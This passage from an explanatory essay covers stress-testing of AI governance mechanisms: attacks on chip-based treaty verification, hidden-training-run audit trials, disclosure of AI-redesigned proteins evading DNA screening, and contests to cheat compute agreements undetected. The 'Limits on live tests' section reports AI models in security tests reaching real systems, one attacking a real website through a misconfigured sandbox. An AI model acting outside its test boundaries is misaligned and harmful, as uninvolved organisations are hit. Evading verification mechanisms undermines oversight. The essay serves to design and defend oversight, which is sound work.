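The paper test requires so few resources that there is little excuse for skipping it. It took a simulation to find the weakness that A100s exposed in the draft treaty's definition of a cluster, but changing a few words fixed it. Fixing it after states had signed would have required negotiating an amendment, perhaps with a government that wanted to keep the loophole.

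Attacking prototypes matters most for parts that nobody can repair later. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risks, has sought research on chip flaws that manufacturers can fix only in the next generation. Finding such a flaw in a prototype sets the manufacturer back some time, but if testers find it after installation, the verifier may have to distrust every chip already in use until owners replace them.

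A field trial has to end early enough for a bad result to delay the mechanism. The June text of the Chip Security Act has the order wrong, because it puts the assessment of tampering after the location checks. The mechanism should also be tested again after major changes, such as a new type of chip or training method, because a fixed three-year interval could leave a new weakness open for most of that time.

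Rules that rely on auditors need no new hardware, so governments can test them sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in August 2026 that a government may already be able to enforce AI rules domestically by threatening legal action, but that none of the technologies for verifying AI computation was mature. Before an audit law takes effect, or before outside evaluators start work inside an AI company, a few companies could volunteer to hide an undeclared training run in their records. The test's organisers could then check whether the auditors found it.

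Such a trial would also show what access auditors need. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models. If the auditors missed the hidden run because nobody had shown them the relevant records, lawmakers could still add a right to see those records.

### Telling the vendors first

Once testers find a weakness, they have to decide whom to tell. A Microsoft-led team faced this decision when it tested the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team wanted to know whether the software would still detect dangerous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them in ways intended to preserve their function.

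Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used computers to create more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, they found that existing software could not detect the variants reliably.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers involved two large DNA suppliers early and worked directly with their senior managers. A larger group, including makers of screening software, then developed repairs in secret. They borrowed this approach from computer security, where researchers often keep a new flaw confidential until the vendor fixes it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the partners worked confidentially for ten months and delayed publication until suppliers had widely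 adopted the repairs. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

Khan and Thorat report that the team's repaired software flagged 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins. Someone who knew which variants it missed could evade it much more than 3 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to keep the detailed results private.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test of four repaired programs. Two performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. The researchers used only variants that at least three of the four programs had caught before, so the results are little evidence of how the programs handle variants that most of them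 had missed. Several of the researchers worked for DNA suppliers or makers of screening software, which gave the team access and skill but made it somewhat less independent, although it did report the failures.

### Secrecy and outside checks

*Science* initially rejected the 2025 paper because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025). The rejection did not surprise Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who wanted to stop malicious readers from reproducing the work. The solution was to release the sensitive material in tiers through IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit.

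The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign agreements that can require confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The system has rules for releasing material once it becomes less dangerous and for finding a successor if IBBIS closes.

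This allows some outside checking, but sceptics still have to trust the committee that chooses the checkers. Withholding data can also make the published results one-sided. Khan and Thorat describe researchers who published how often a common DNA search tool raised false alarms but withheld the cases in which it missed dangerous sequences. Readers could therefore judge how much trouble the tool would cause honest customers, but not how much protection it gave.

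Reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it works less well for a treaty than for DNA suppliers. The suppliers want to keep out malicious customers, so they have good reason to work with someone who finds a flaw. Under a treaty, the states that have to approve a repair may include the one most likely to exploit the flaw. Testers could tell all the parties at the same time so that none gains a private advantage, but every party could then cheat until the repair was ready.

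Repairs could also take much longer than the months a software maker may need to fix a flaw, because a new generation of chips may take years. If testers promised to say nothing until the repair was complete, officials could keep promoting a mechanism they knew was broken. The Swiss voting flaw, which stayed partly unrepaired from 2017 to 2019, shows the risk of relying on vendors to finish repairs without outside scrutiny.

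A better compromise might be to publish the result at once and the method later. The public report would give the testers' budget, the number of attempts, the class of weakness and how often the verifier caught the attack. The parties' engineers would receive enough detail to design a repair, and only a few people would have the complete attack. The testers should set a date to review whether to release more, so that officials can't postpone the decision indefinitely.

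### Limits on live tests

A live test can affect people who never agreed to take part. SC Media reports that in 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the organisations it contacted had not noticed. In a separate test of an OpenAI model, the supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet and the fictional target shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked. The testing company, Irregular, later traced its customers' incidents to the same fault in one test scenario.

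Testing a governance mechanism carries similar risks. A false customs declaration could delay real cargo, and a simulated secret data centre could alarm a rival government that didn't know about the exercise. Organisers need a written list of permitted targets and someone with the authority to stop the test at any time. SC Media's commentary also recommends keeping a dated record of the set-up and network access for every run. If the testing company later discovers a fault, it can use these records to warn every client whose tests used the same set-up.

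Safety measures can make a test less realistic. The NRC gave plants ten weeks' notice of an exercise and kept regular guards on duty alongside those taking part. A surprise attack on a nuclear plant would have been reckless, but the NRC could at least keep the targets secret from all but a few people at the plant. In an AI trial, the site manager and a government official could know the date without telling the inspectors.

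Organisers should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. Khan and Thorat describe an experiment in which researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for dangerous DNA. Most of the suppliers filled them, but the industry's consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. Harmless substitutes can make such tests safer, though Khan and Thorat warn that very cautious tests may miss serious problems.

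### Who pays for the attacks?

Longview Philanthropy has offered $2 million to $10 million for research on using AI hardware to enforce rules, including attacks on existing chips and contests between builders and breakers. It was mainly interested in evaders who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. It thought such hardware was unnecessary for checking ordinary companies and probably could not stop a state willing to cheat openly. It also hoped testers might credibly demonstrate the absence of vulnerabilities, but a failed attack cannot show that none exist.

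If testers had to buy their own equipment, even $10 million would buy only three rack-sized AI systems, which IFP says can cost more than $3 million each. IFP also estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026 drew over 100 researchers and engineers, but many of them presumably work mainly in related fields. FAR.AI also listed small research grants and a programme for founding new organisations, both with application deadlines in June.

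IFP proposes that industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly lead a consortium that would lend equipment to testers. Its most ambitious idea is a contest between teams from companies or national AI institutes. Each team would receive a small cluster of chips, sign mock agreements about how to use it, and try to cheat. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. Judges would first attack each team's verification system on paper.

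Each cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough for nearly 1,000 H100s, so the teams could attempt a realistic violation of the imaginary treaty. But an AI company that took part might later be subject to the system it was attacking. Like Wackenhut, it would have a reason to hold back, and it might value a secret method of cheating more than a prize.

For this reason the organisers would also need attackers with no stake in the companies' success. IFP suggests that American intelligence agencies attack a pilot data centre built for verification. These agencies would be among the most capable testers, but after the Dual_EC affair other governments would have good reason to doubt that the agencies had reported everything they found.
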